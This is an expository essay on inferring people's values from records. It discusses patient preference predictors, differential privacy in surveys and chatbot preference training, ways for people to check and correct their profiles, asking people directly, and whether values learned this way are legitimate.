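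In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the Patient Preference Predictor, a computer program to predict what a patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007. The program would base its predictions on a survey asking many people about imaginary medical situations, and on how their answers varied with characteristics such as age and religion. Critics replied that this treats the patient merely as a member of her demographic group, when she may have had her own reasons for wanting something else.

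Earp and colleagues propose a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. They would further train a general language model on a patient's emails, social media posts, medical records, and perhaps purchases and browsing history. Doctors and relatives could then ask it what the patient would want. It would also predict how she would want the decision made (for example, how much say her family should have) and how certain she would be. The designers could give medical records more influence than purchases by training the model on them more times.

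The proposal is meant to supplement relatives' judgment, ideally with permission the patient gave while she still could. Earp and colleagues argue that it would be more accurate than a demographic predictor, cover situations no survey had asked about, and respect autonomy better because it draws on the patient's own words and choices. They also cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still prioritized involving their family after learning how often relatives don't know what a patient wants.

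### What the critics say

The proposal drew fifteen responses in the *American Journal of Bioethics* alone. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to all the published criticism its authors knew of.

One set of objections concerns the data. People present themselves flatteringly online, and the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin points out that a model's answers can vary with irrelevant features of the question, such as its politeness. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives are also sensitive to how a question is framed, and that people try to look good in formal instructions too. These replies are fair, but they show only that the alternatives have the same faults.

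The data are also better for some patients than for others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often contain little information about what marginalised patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on those records could wrongly infer that patients who distrust doctors want to be kept alive whatever their condition.

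Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the designers. If a patient's records contain evidence of what she wanted, her family should look at that evidence. If the records contain none, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population, and it may phrase this guess in the patient's own style so that it sounds like her.

She imagines a woman called Alice who belonged for years to a church that forbids withdrawing life support from paralysed people. Alice has recently confided her doubts to a friend but still defends the church's position to her family. Her statements supporting that position far outnumber her doubts, so a model trained on all of them would probably reproduce it. Giving extra weight to private messages wouldn't help, because she expressed both views in private messages.

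Marchegiani suggests instead a search tool that would find relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date and source. This is an improvement for Alice, because her family would see that her views had been changing. But they would also see what she had been hiding from them, and Marchegiani admits that her tool is worse for privacy.

Her dilemma leaves out cases in which the evidence is relevant but indirect. Someone who has never mentioned life support may have written a great deal about independence, pain and being a burden. A relative would draw on all of it, and a model could too, but both would be relying on general beliefs about how such attitudes relate to views on life support.

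The search tool also makes inferences, because it sorts what it finds into evidence for and against treatment. In Marchegiani's sample output, signing up as an organ donor counts as a sign that Alice may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, but many donors want doctors to do everything possible to save them first.

Other critics would object even to a perfectly accurate predictor. The bioethicist Marco Annoni argues that autonomy involves taking part in a decision, so correctly predicting a patient's choice isn't enough to respect her autonomy. In his view, the patient must have expressed the preference through an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive, rather than having someone else extract it from her emails.

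Annoni is right that a prediction is not a decision. But an unconscious patient can't take part in the decision with or without a prediction, and when relatives guess what she would want, that isn't her decision either. His argument is stronger against calling the prediction her choice than against using it as evidence when there is nothing better. One suggestion in the commentaries that comes close to satisfying him is for the program to draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, which she could then correct and sign.

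Another difficulty is deciding whether the program should predict what a patient would have said or follow her deeper values. This is the earlier distinction between revealed and considered preferences. Suppose a patient always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that the program should follow her deeper values and not refuse an intravenous drug on her behalf. But researchers mostly test predictors against people's answers to imaginary medical situations, so a program that reproduced this patient's refusals would score well even though it failed to follow those values.

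### What tests have found

Two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, later built a predictor with colleagues. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a study of ageing. The researchers trained three models to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

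That is only slightly above the 68% in the 2006 review, and how good it is depends on how the answers were divided. If 65% of participants had wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would have been right 65% of the time. The models also learned from survey answers about a single decision, whereas Earp and colleagues propose to learn from a person's own writings and apply the result to any decision.

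Language models have had mixed results in predicting people's choices. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, a conference poster, GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with 69.9% accuracy. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had language models predict a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and found that giving them 20 examples of that person's decisions hardly helped. The examples did contain useful information, because a small conventional model trained on them was right 82% of the time when people had to choose one patient.

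Earp and colleagues put more hope in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model use the transcripts to predict each person's answers to a social survey. The model matched people's answers about 69% of the time, and people matched their own answers about 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85%, an accuracy that Earp and colleagues say would be much better than most relatives manage. But the 68% for relatives is not adjusted in this way, so the fair comparison is with the model's 69%, and even those two figures come from quite different questions.

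People seem to like such a system when they can respond to it. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% agreement with an AI agent that 15 workshop participants trained to represent them in planning their future care. These participants could correct the agent and reconsider their own views as they went, which an unconscious patient cannot do.

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished and formally tested their own prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes the version now in development as a "patient co-pilot". This version learns what matters to a patient by presenting her with medical scenarios while she can still respond, and it allows for her priorities to change. The project began as an attempt to infer patients' wishes from existing records, but it now relies largely on asking them.

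## Safeguards: private computation, correction and asking directly

Some safeguards let an organisation learn from records while hiding what each person contributed. Others let people see and correct a finished profile. Asking people directly can make the records unnecessary.

### Noisy answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of the 10,000 adults in Noreen's town think gambling is wrong. Before answering, each person secretly spins a spinner. If it lands on a section covering three quarters of the dial, they answer truthfully. Otherwise, they give the opposite answer. If Noreen says "yes", only she knows whether that is her real opinion. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed a similar method in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects.

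The researcher can still work out the town's average. If 30% of people truly hold the view, the share who say "yes" will be about

$$0.30\times0.75+0.70\times0.25=0.40.$$

If nobody held the view, 25% would still say "yes", and if everybody did, 75% would. So the researcher subtracts 0.25 and divides by the difference, 0.50:

$$\frac{0.40-0.25}{0.50}=0.30.$$

The standard error (the typical size of the random error in the estimate) is about one percentage point with 10,000 answers but would be about ten points with 100, so the method works badly for small groups.

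This survey satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a system's output. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it in 2006. A randomised procedure *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *O* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta.$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ allows for a tiny chance that the limit fails, which is zero in the survey. Noreen says "yes" with probability 0.75 if she holds the view and 0.25 if she doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

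For someone who sees Noreen's "yes", the chance that she thinks gambling is wrong rises from 30% to 56%, which still leaves plenty of doubt. But the protection weakens with repetition, because the ε values of her answers add up. Suppose her phone reported every night whether she had opened a betting site, with fresh noise each time. After a month, someone could use the same arithmetic that recovers the town's average to estimate Noreen's own betting rate. The standard error would be about 17 points, small enough to distinguish someone who bets on most nights from someone who never does.

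Differential privacy also doesn't stop anyone from applying the survey's results to Noreen. Suppose 1,000 of the townspeople use a Bible app, and their noisy answers imply that 60% of them think gambling is wrong, give or take three points. A company that sees the app on Noreen's phone can now estimate a 60% chance that she thinks so too, even if she never took part in the survey. Her noisy "yes" would have revealed less. Differential privacy limits how much the results can depend on her record, and the pattern among the app's users is practically the same with or without it.

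### Private preferences in chatbot training

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. In a common method, direct preference optimisation, each choice pushes the model towards the preferred response. If the prompt is about abortion, the choice may reveal the person's politics. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, developed a way to hide the choice, treating the prompt and the two responses as public.

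The push has a size ψ between 0 and 1, and it is smaller when the model already favours the chosen response. Had the person chosen the other response, the push would have been ψ - 1, in the opposite direction. Jiang and colleagues replace ψ with

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},\\[2ex]\psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.\end{cases}$$

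At ε = ln 3, the push is ψ + 0.5 three times out of four and ψ - 1.5 otherwise, so its average is still ψ. Either push could also have come from the opposite choice, so someone who sees it can't be sure what the person preferred. Each training step uses the same correction as the survey researcher. Without it, flipping some of the choices at random would bias the model.

They tested the method on public data about which chatbot responses people found helpful and harmless. The table gives results for one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy is the share of unseen response pairs for which training favoured the one people preferred, so guessing would score 50%.

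| Training method | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | – | 64.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 1 | 63.6% |
| Flipping choices at random | 1 | 60.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.5 | 59.4% |
| Flipping choices at random | 0.5 | 58.6% |
| Standard private training, which also protects the text | 16 | 55% |

Relative to a 50% baseline, the new method at ε = 1 kept about nine-tenths of what the model would have learned without privacy protection. At ε = 0.5, it kept a little under two-thirds. Standard private training, which adds noise to everything the model learns from an example, including the text, did worst despite a much looser privacy limit. It also took six times as long as ordinary training.

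The researchers also tried to recover people's choices from the trained models. Ordinary training made the choices in the training data about ten percentage points easier to guess, beyond any improvement on unseen pairs. With the private method at ε = 0.5, this extra advantage almost vanished. The improvement on unseen pairs remains because the training is meant to predict what strangers will prefer.

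The limit applies to each choice separately. If Noreen's view of gambling affected 20 of her choices, each protected at ε = 1, the combined limit would be ε = 20, which guarantees almost no protection. Jiang and colleagues leave the task of protecting all of one person's data together for future work.

Prompts can reveal more than choices. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks a chatbot about his early-onset Parkinson's disease. They protect the prompt, both responses and the choice between them. Their method adds noise only while training a reward model, a program that scores responses. A public language model then writes several responses, and the reward model picks one. This last step uses no more private data, so it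 causes no further privacy loss.

Cho and Sun's reward model agreed with people's choices on 58.9% of unseen pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two other private methods scored 52% to 53%, although Cho and Sun had to score those differently, by which response the trained model found more probable. They suspect that loosening the privacy limit barely helped their own method because its simple scoring component had already learned all it could. If so, these figures are weak evidence of how much privacy protection itself reduces accuracy.

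Their theoretical results show more clearly who loses accuracy when privacy is protected. In a simplified setting, the extra error due to privacy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of records, while ordinary statistical error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number itself. A company with millions of records would therefore lose very little accuracy, but a small religious community training a model on its own members' values could lose a good deal.

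*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses differential privacy to produce artificial preference data that developers can use with several training methods. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) reports experiments that added examples teaching a model to prefer responses that respect privacy. A very small model became worse at recognising harmless responses as it received more of these examples, but a larger model did not.

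### Working back from a trained system

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a program's goals from its actions, as it can a person's. If a program has learned to serve Noreen, its goals are partly hers. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested whether differential privacy hides a program's goals in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* They trained programs to cross 24 small simulated grids, where different squares carried different rewards, with privacy settings from ε = 0.1 to no privacy. They then tried to reconstruct the rewards, acting as an attacker who knew the grid and the program's behaviour.

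The size of the error did not depend on ε, and they conclude that a private program does not keep its rewards private. The result shows that more noise didn't make the attack harder, not that the attack worked well, and a ten-by-ten grid is much simpler than a person's life. Still, there is reason to expect trouble outside the grid. In a survey, Noreen's answer can be hidden among 10,000 others, but an assistant that acts for her alone is useful only if it does what she wants, and anyone watching it can see what that is. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of security and privacy, describes methods for making a program's goals harder to infer from its behaviour. An assistant that used one of these methods would presumably have to serve her less directly.

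### Keeping the data on the phone

A company can also learn from records without collecting them. In federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016:

1. A server sends the current model to many phones.
2. Each phone improves its copy using its owner's records.
3. The phone sends back the changes to the model and keeps the records.
4. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts again.

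A stolen server then contains no browsing histories, but the changes can still reveal personal information. In a simple model with one number for each website, training on Noreen's phone would alter only the numbers for sites she had visited, so her changes would show that she had visited the betting site. Encryption can prevent this by letting the server see only the total of the changes from many phones, and the phones can also add noise. The owner of the finished model can still use it to guess anyone's values.

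A profile can stay on the phone too. Shaikh and colleagues strongly recommend that people keep General User Models on their own computers or on servers they control. In their tests, the statements about each participant stayed on that person's computer, but the language models ran on machines managed by the research team, so those machines had to process the participants' emails and screen activity. One participant said that if they didn't know and trust the researcher, "I would never install this thing."

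Local storage stops a broker from buying the profile, as long as no app with permission to search it passes on what it finds. It doesn't stop harmful use on the phone itself. A betting app could use the profile to time its offers to Noreen without sending any records to the company.

### Filtering what goes into a profile

Before Shaikh and colleagues' system stores an observation, a language model looks up what the user's profile already contains about how they share information. It then answers five questions based on contextual integrity: whether the user is disclosing anything new, what type of information it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether the system should receive it. In the paper's example, a professor types his banking password. According to his profile, he is careful with passwords and discusses money only with his wife, so the system discards the observation.

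When 18 people checked 180 of the resulting statements, they flagged seven as violations of their privacy. The researchers call this a "non-negligible number". They don't report how many violations there would have been without the filter, so it is hard to tell how much it helped. One person was surprised to see friends' names. In the later trial with screenshots, the system kept information on sensitive topics because a participant had discussed them with other people. She thought the system's standards should be stricter than her own habits implied, and that people should be able to check the audit themselves.

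She has a point, since people tell their friends things that they wouldn't tell a computer program. The filter also has to read private material to reject it, and a record of what someone keeps from whom is itself sensitive. The filter checks each observation as it arrives, so it can accept Noreen's stop at the church hall one day and her visit to a betting site on another. The profile then contains everything needed to connect the two.

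### Seeing and correcting the result

Monteiro and colleagues gave people a tool that linked every inference the system had made to the ChatGPT messages behind it. Participants used these links to check whether the system had misread a real message or made something up. One man found that it had inferred an interest in acting from his brainstorming for a course called "acting for business". Some inferences came from messages typed by someone else who shared the account.

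Participants wanted different remedies for different problems.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The inference is wrong | A single request treated as a habit | Correct or withdraw it |
| It is true, but other people shouldn't see it | A researcher's unpublished ideas | Keep it, but restrict who can use it |
| It was useful only for one task | Details from a temporary chat | Let it expire |
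| Another company wants it | An advertiser asks for it | Ask permission for each recipient and purpose |

A single off switch for personalisation offers none of these choices. Monteiro and colleagues argue that better controls could also make a system more useful, because many of the inferences that bothered people would have led to bad advice.

Their study doesn't show whether people would use the controls, because it paid participants $20 to spend about 90 minutes on nothing but reviewing inferences. Experience with privacy notices is discouraging. *A Value-Centered Exploration of Data Privacy and Personalized Privacy Assistants* (Carter, 2022) cites one estimate that only 0.24% of people read privacy policies online, and another that reading every policy a person meets in a year would take 244 hours. Checking profiles could be a similar burden. If a system wrote 20 statements about Noreen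 a day and she spent ten seconds on each, checking them would take about 20 hours a year. Two of the five people in Shaikh and colleagues' screenshot trial sometimes forgot that the system was running.

Checking only the important statements would help, but someone has to decide which ones are important. Monteiro and colleagues' tool ranks inferences by how sensitive a language model rates them. They warn that sensitivity alone is not enough, because people also object to inferences that are weakly supported or surprising.

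People can check factual statements about themselves more easily than judgements of their values or abilities. A link to a pasted job advert quickly exposes a factual mistake. Shaikh and colleagues' participants could easily point to the websites and messages behind a statement about where they worked, but found it harder to explain judgements of their values or abilities. In such cases the evidence may be real and still not support the conclusion. If Noreen reads that she values excitement and follows a link to her visits to the betting site, she can confirm that the visits happened, but she still has to decide what they mean. A confident explanation from the system may influence her, as one influenced the man who came to doubt his own concern for national security.

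### Asking with scenarios

Exosoul, a project in Italy, aims to build software that represents a person's ethics when she deals with automated systems. It assumes that she obeys the law and concentrates on "soft ethics", the choices that the law leaves open. The project's questionnaire has thirteen short scenarios. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the ticket machine at a post office breaks down as the respondent is leaving, and a clerk starts writing numbers by hand for a messy queue. Respondents say whether they would stop and help. In another, the gate of a private park is open, nobody is around, and the fruit on the trees is ripe. Respondents say whether they would go in and steal some.

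People answer yes or no, then rate from 1 to 5 how much four things influenced their choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experience, and respect for the law. These ratings provide people's own account of their reasons, which behavioural records lack.

To cover scenarios not covered by its questions, the proposed software would group scenarios by which of the four reasons they test, which gives 2⁴ = 16 groups. The post office scenario tests only concern for others, so the software would apply the answer to every other scenario that tests only concern for others. This is a large inference, because Noreen might hurry past the clerk and yet spend every Saturday driving an elderly neighbour to the shops.

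The software must also check whether an answer fits the reasons given for it. Donati and colleagues would accept an answer from someone who helps the clerk and rates consequences for others 4, but reject it if the rating were 1. They have no working method for this check and, for now, assume that one exists. The check may be harder to design than they suggest. A woman who used to work in a post office might help out of habit, rating personal experience 5 and consequences for others 1. Her answer makes sense, but the check would reject it. Even when an answer passes, the label can be too strong. Someone who takes the fruit and gives the law a low rating is labelled "law defying", but one choice about an apple is weak evidence of that disposition.

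Asking therefore still involves inference, which needs the kind of assumptions about normal motives that Armstrong and Mindermann identified in inferences from behaviour. But Noreen knows which question she answered and can object to the conclusion immediately.

### Asking fewer and better questions

Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society*, looked for questions that would let software choose a person's privacy settings. They reanalysed data from an earlier study of fitness apps and found that a few general questions about privacy distinguished groups of users better than a longer set about fitness apps. They sorted people into three groups, from those who pay no attention to privacy to those who worry about it a great deal, and built a program that recommends the settings chosen by similar people.

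Clear groups may not accurately describe their members, and settings borrowed from similar people are also a guess. The study also found that people's descriptions of what kind of user they were didn't match how they acted. It is probably safer to ask Noreen whether a weather app may sell her location than whether she is a private person.

Carter proposes a "value-centered privacy assistant", which would help people choose apps that suit their values. Many designers try to nudge people towards more privacy, for instance by showing how often an app has used their location. Carter objects that this can make people act on a wish that isn't really theirs, which fails to respect their autonomy. Her assistant would instead accept the choice of someone who has thought about it and is happy to share their data. It would still have to find out what each user values. Reading users' records would create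 the profile that many of them want to avoid, so the assistant should ask them.

Language models can ask people follow-up questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li and colleagues had a model interview people about subjects such as when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and then predict their judgements of new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions that people wrote themselves, and people found them less effort. The interviews also raised considerations that people hadn't thought of, which helps someone who is still forming a view but gives the interviewer some influence over that view.

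Later researchers trained models to ask better questions. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues rewarded a model for questions that made a good final answer more likely. After two rounds of training, its answers beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks. The users were language models playing invented people, so the experiment did not test whether real users would get bored or stop answering partway through.

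### When are records worth using?

| Method | Accuracy | Effort | What the person discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of browsing and app logs | About 62% of people on the correct side of the median for purity | Almost none | Every site and app used |
| A month of chats with a companion chatbot | Rank correlation of 0.58 with a questionnaire | 159 messages on average | Everything said in the chats |
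| A questionnaire with 57 items | The standard for judging the chats | About ten minutes, at ten seconds an item | 57 answers |

The comparison is biased towards the questionnaire, because researchers score the other methods by how well they reproduce questionnaire answers. But most participants in the chat study also preferred the questionnaire's picture of them. Asking someone questions for ten minutes seems to be a better way to learn their values than observing them for a month, while revealing much less personal information.

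Records are more useful for facts that people get wrong, such as the sports bettors' losses. They may also be the only source when someone can't answer, like the unconscious patient. Some people want to see a pattern in their own lives that they hadn't noticed, and they can keep the profile to themselves.

Cost is a weaker reason to use records than it seems, even for someone who only wants a town's average. The same correction applies to a classifier that is right 62% of the time as to the spinner, which has people answer truthfully 75% of the time. With 10,000 people, the classifier's estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points, compared with one for the spinner. Two months of logs would therefore have to make the classifier much more accurate than one month's to match a single survey question that a quarter of people answered falsely. The spinner's error rate is also the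 same everywhere, whereas a classifier's can change from town to town. The survey's weakness is that some people won't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest.

A system can also combine observing people with asking them questions. One participant in Shaikh and colleagues' study suggested that when the system was unsure, it should ask her a question before offering help, such as whether she was familiar with PowerPoint. Such a system would need to ask only a few questions, where its guesses were weakest. A system that infers values should probably also ask when it is confident but a mistake would matter.

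Noreen's bank could use this approach. After noticing the late payments, it could ask her on a Sunday afternoon whether she wanted it to block betting payments after eleven at night. It wouldn't need to estimate how strongly she is tempted or decide whether she is religious. The betting company could ask her the same question, but it would lose money if she said yes.

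## Whether values learned this way are legitimate

Suppose a company accurately inferred the values of everyone in Noreen's town, protected their privacy, and built an assistant that follows whatever most of them appear to value. The townspeople might still have good reason to object to the assistant treating them according to those values.

### From what people do to what they ought to do

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) applies his complaint to machines. If few people tell the truth, it doesn't follow that lying is ethical, because the premise contains nothing about right and wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel,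 2020) adds that people's actions and beliefs can be mistaken, so AI can't become ethical just by learning from their choices.

Kim and colleagues distinguish mimetic design, which copies what people do or say they value, from anchored design, which bases a machine's values on things worth valuing for their own sake. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in well-known cases, such as when a madman with a gun asks where your spouse is.

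A designer can close the logical gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. This makes the argument valid, but the premise is hard to accept because most people cheat a little. The designer could first remove the cheating from the data, but then the machine would be following the designer's principles as well as people's behaviour. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. It learned good behaviour because those pedestrians were considerate, whereas on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle.

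Children also learn norms by watching, and nobody thinks this makes their morals illegitimate. The comparison is right about how norms are learned, but Kim and colleagues reply that parents reward behaviour they already believe to be good, which teaches a rule without justifying it. A child who has learned a rule by imitation can also ask why it exists, and may later drop it. The comparison therefore supports learning from behaviour combined with correction and argument, which a company's logs don't provide.

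Frequent behaviour may not even be a norm, let alone right. Suppose that 60% of cars on the road past Noreen's house exceed the speed limit. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm of speeding would require drivers to believe that others expect them to speed. Many of these drivers probably believe that others expect them not to, and would be angry if someone sped past their children's school. On a motorway where people flash their headlights at anyone who keeps to the limit, speeding may be a norm. Location data would look much the same on both roads. Even on the motorway, the norm wouldn't show that speeding was right, since the people it endangers may never have accepted it.

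Kim and colleagues do give observation a job. One of their principles is that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. Someone steals a watch from an open display because she wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and she couldn't get away with it. In symbols, an action *A* by person *a* for reasons *C* passes the test only if

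$$\Diamond_a P\Big(C(a)\wedge A(a)\wedge \forall x\,\big(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\Big).$$

The part in the large brackets describes a situation in which her reasons hold, she acts, and everyone else treats the same reasons as justifying the same action. *P* means that this is physically possible, and $\Diamond_a$ means that she can rationally believe it.

Whether a plan passes can depend on local habits. In some places, drivers push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. The plan passes there because everyone already acts on it and traffic keeps flowing. Records could establish that this custom exists, but it takes the principle to explain why it matters. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) restricts machine learning to checking facts of this kind.

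However, the answer can change depending on how someone's reasons are described, and Kim and colleagues say they don't defend their choice of principles in detail. Anchoring a machine in principles keeps it from copying bad behaviour, but doesn't settle whose principles it should follow.

### Whose behaviour is in the records

Suppose that Noreen's town has equal numbers of office workers and shift workers. Among office workers, 70% think people ought to answer work messages in the evening. Among shift workers, 30% do, so the true figure for the town is 50%. But office workers sit at computers all day and supply 80% of the records. The pooled estimate is

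$$0.8\times0.70+0.2\times0.30=0.62.$$

An assistant that follows the majority in its records would start reminding everyone about unanswered messages at nine in the evening, although the town is evenly split. Ten times as many records would still give 62%, but the figure would look more certain.

The company could correct this by weighting the records, as pollsters do. If it counts each office worker's record as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a record and each shift worker's as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, the estimate becomes 50%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. With one record per person, 1,000 lopsided records, once weighted, give about as precise an estimate as 640 balanced ones.

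Weighting also assumes that the shift workers who leave records think like those who don't. If most of the recorded workers are supervisors, and half of them support the rule, the weighted estimate is 60%, and the mistake can't be detected from the records.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, recommend deciding deliberately who should be heard when people rate chatbot responses. Developers have often recruited these raters through crowdwork sites, but they could instead select a representative group, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let those affected elect representatives. Small children and animals might need someone to speak for them.

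Even representing every group in proportion may not be enough. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that if most raters don't notice some kinds of discrimination, a system trained on their average judgement won't detect them either. They suggest that it may be better to give more weight to the people a harm affects most, who also tend to know most about it. A shift worker who has to be up at four has more at stake in a nine o'clock reminder than an office worker does. How much more her view should count is a moral question that can't be settled by collecting more records.

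### When people disagree

Weighting produces the right average, but the average doesn't show that most office workers support the rule and most shift workers oppose it. Social choice theory studies how a group can make a decision when its members disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, applied here to the invented question of what a chatbot should do when someone asks for betting tips.

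| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Give tips | Give tips with a warning | Refuse |
| 4 | Give tips | Refuse | Give tips with a warning |
| 9 | Give tips with a warning | Refuse | Give tips |
| 4 | Refuse | Give tips | Give tips with a warning |
| 2 | Refuse | Give tips with a warning | Give tips |

The winner depends on how one counts:

- **Borda count.** Each first choice earns two points and each second choice one. Refusing wins with 25 points, against 24 for a warning and 20 for plain tips.
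- **Instant runoff.** Refusing has the fewest first choices, so it drops out and its six supporters' votes pass to their second choices. Plain tips then beat a warning by 12 to 11.
- **Ranked pairs.** Head to head, plain tips beat a warning by 12 to 11, a warning beats refusing by 13 to 10, and refusing beats plain tips by 15 to 8. These results go round in a circle, so the method drops the narrowest one. A warning comes first.

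In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all four of these conditions: it always produces a consistent ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it never lets one person's preferences decide every result whatever everyone else wants.

Common ways of training chatbots on people's choices amount to a Borda count, so a developer who has never thought about voting rules is probably using one. Borda counts can go wrong when two options are nearly identical, as a chatbot's candidate responses often are. Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing the rule explicitly. Several people would rank the same responses, and the chosen rule would combine their rankings before training. Alternatively, a model could simulate how a representative group would rate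 each response. The chatbot could also give the user several responses that together represent the group.

Gârbacea responds to the same problem differently, arguing that models should learn each person's preferences instead of averaging them. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like answers with caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. She expects personalisation to help the minority without making anyone else worse off.

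That is true if the system knows what each person likes. But suppose it has to guess from records and guesses correctly for 62% of people in each group, the accuracy estimated earlier for predictions of purity.

| Method | Direct group satisfied | Caveats group satisfied | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers for all | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Guess each person's preference | 62% | 62% | 62% |
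| Ask each person | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing people's values spreads dissatisfaction more fairly, which may be worth doing, but it barely reduces the total and makes many people in the majority worse off. The better argument for personalisation supports asking people what they value rather than guessing.

Personalisation also can't settle matters that people share. Noreen's assistant can be blunt and her neighbour's gentle, but the two neighbours can't have different speed limits on the same road. If the company sent evening reminders only to people who support the rule, their replies would still reach colleagues who don't. Conitzer and colleagues compare separate AI systems to a group of diners who split up because they disagree about restaurants. They note that a national government may not be able to split this way, and that separate systems with different goals could conflict.

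### Values that models express less readily

Personalised models may also serve some people better than others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh selected 152 people's value profiles to be as different as possible, then tested how well a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, could adapt its advice to each. The model responded to invented dilemmas in which values conflicted. Another model rated the values in each response, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the person's own ranking of the relevant values.

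| What the model had to go on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 |
| The values most relevant to the dilemma | 0.37 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra training on expressing them | 0.52 |

Demographic facts were practically useless, which is a good reason not to infer Noreen's values from her age and ethnicity. With the best method, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on which value a person held most strongly. The model generally adapted best to people who put care for others or tolerance first, and worst to those who put power, status or achievement first. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed a similar gap. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that language models more easily express values that match their cautious, prosocial defaults.

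Human readers noticed much less change than these correlations suggest. In a separate test, people rated the presence of the most relevant values at 4.62 on a six-point scale when the prompt included those values, compared with 4.44 in ordinary responses.

Users have not agreed to a model that is slow to help anyone dominate others, and this limit appears to be a side effect of training. Some people will welcome it, but wanting to succeed at work isn't a vice. The problem could be worse if the profiles came from records, because Yun and colleagues' system tended to underestimate how much people valued power. An ambitious person might get an inaccurate profile and then a model that didn't fully follow it.

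### Data taken without consent

If the company collected its records without real consent, what it learned may still be true. Covert records may even be better evidence than voluntary ones, because people who don't know they are being recorded can't opt out or improve their behaviour because of it.

Accuracy alone doesn't give a company the right to use what it has learned about people's values. Courts in some countries exclude reliable evidence that the police obtained illegally, partly so that the police don't benefit from breaking the rules. The FTC has applied similar thinking to software. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, which it had accused of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos, and the FTC did not need to show that the models were inaccurate.

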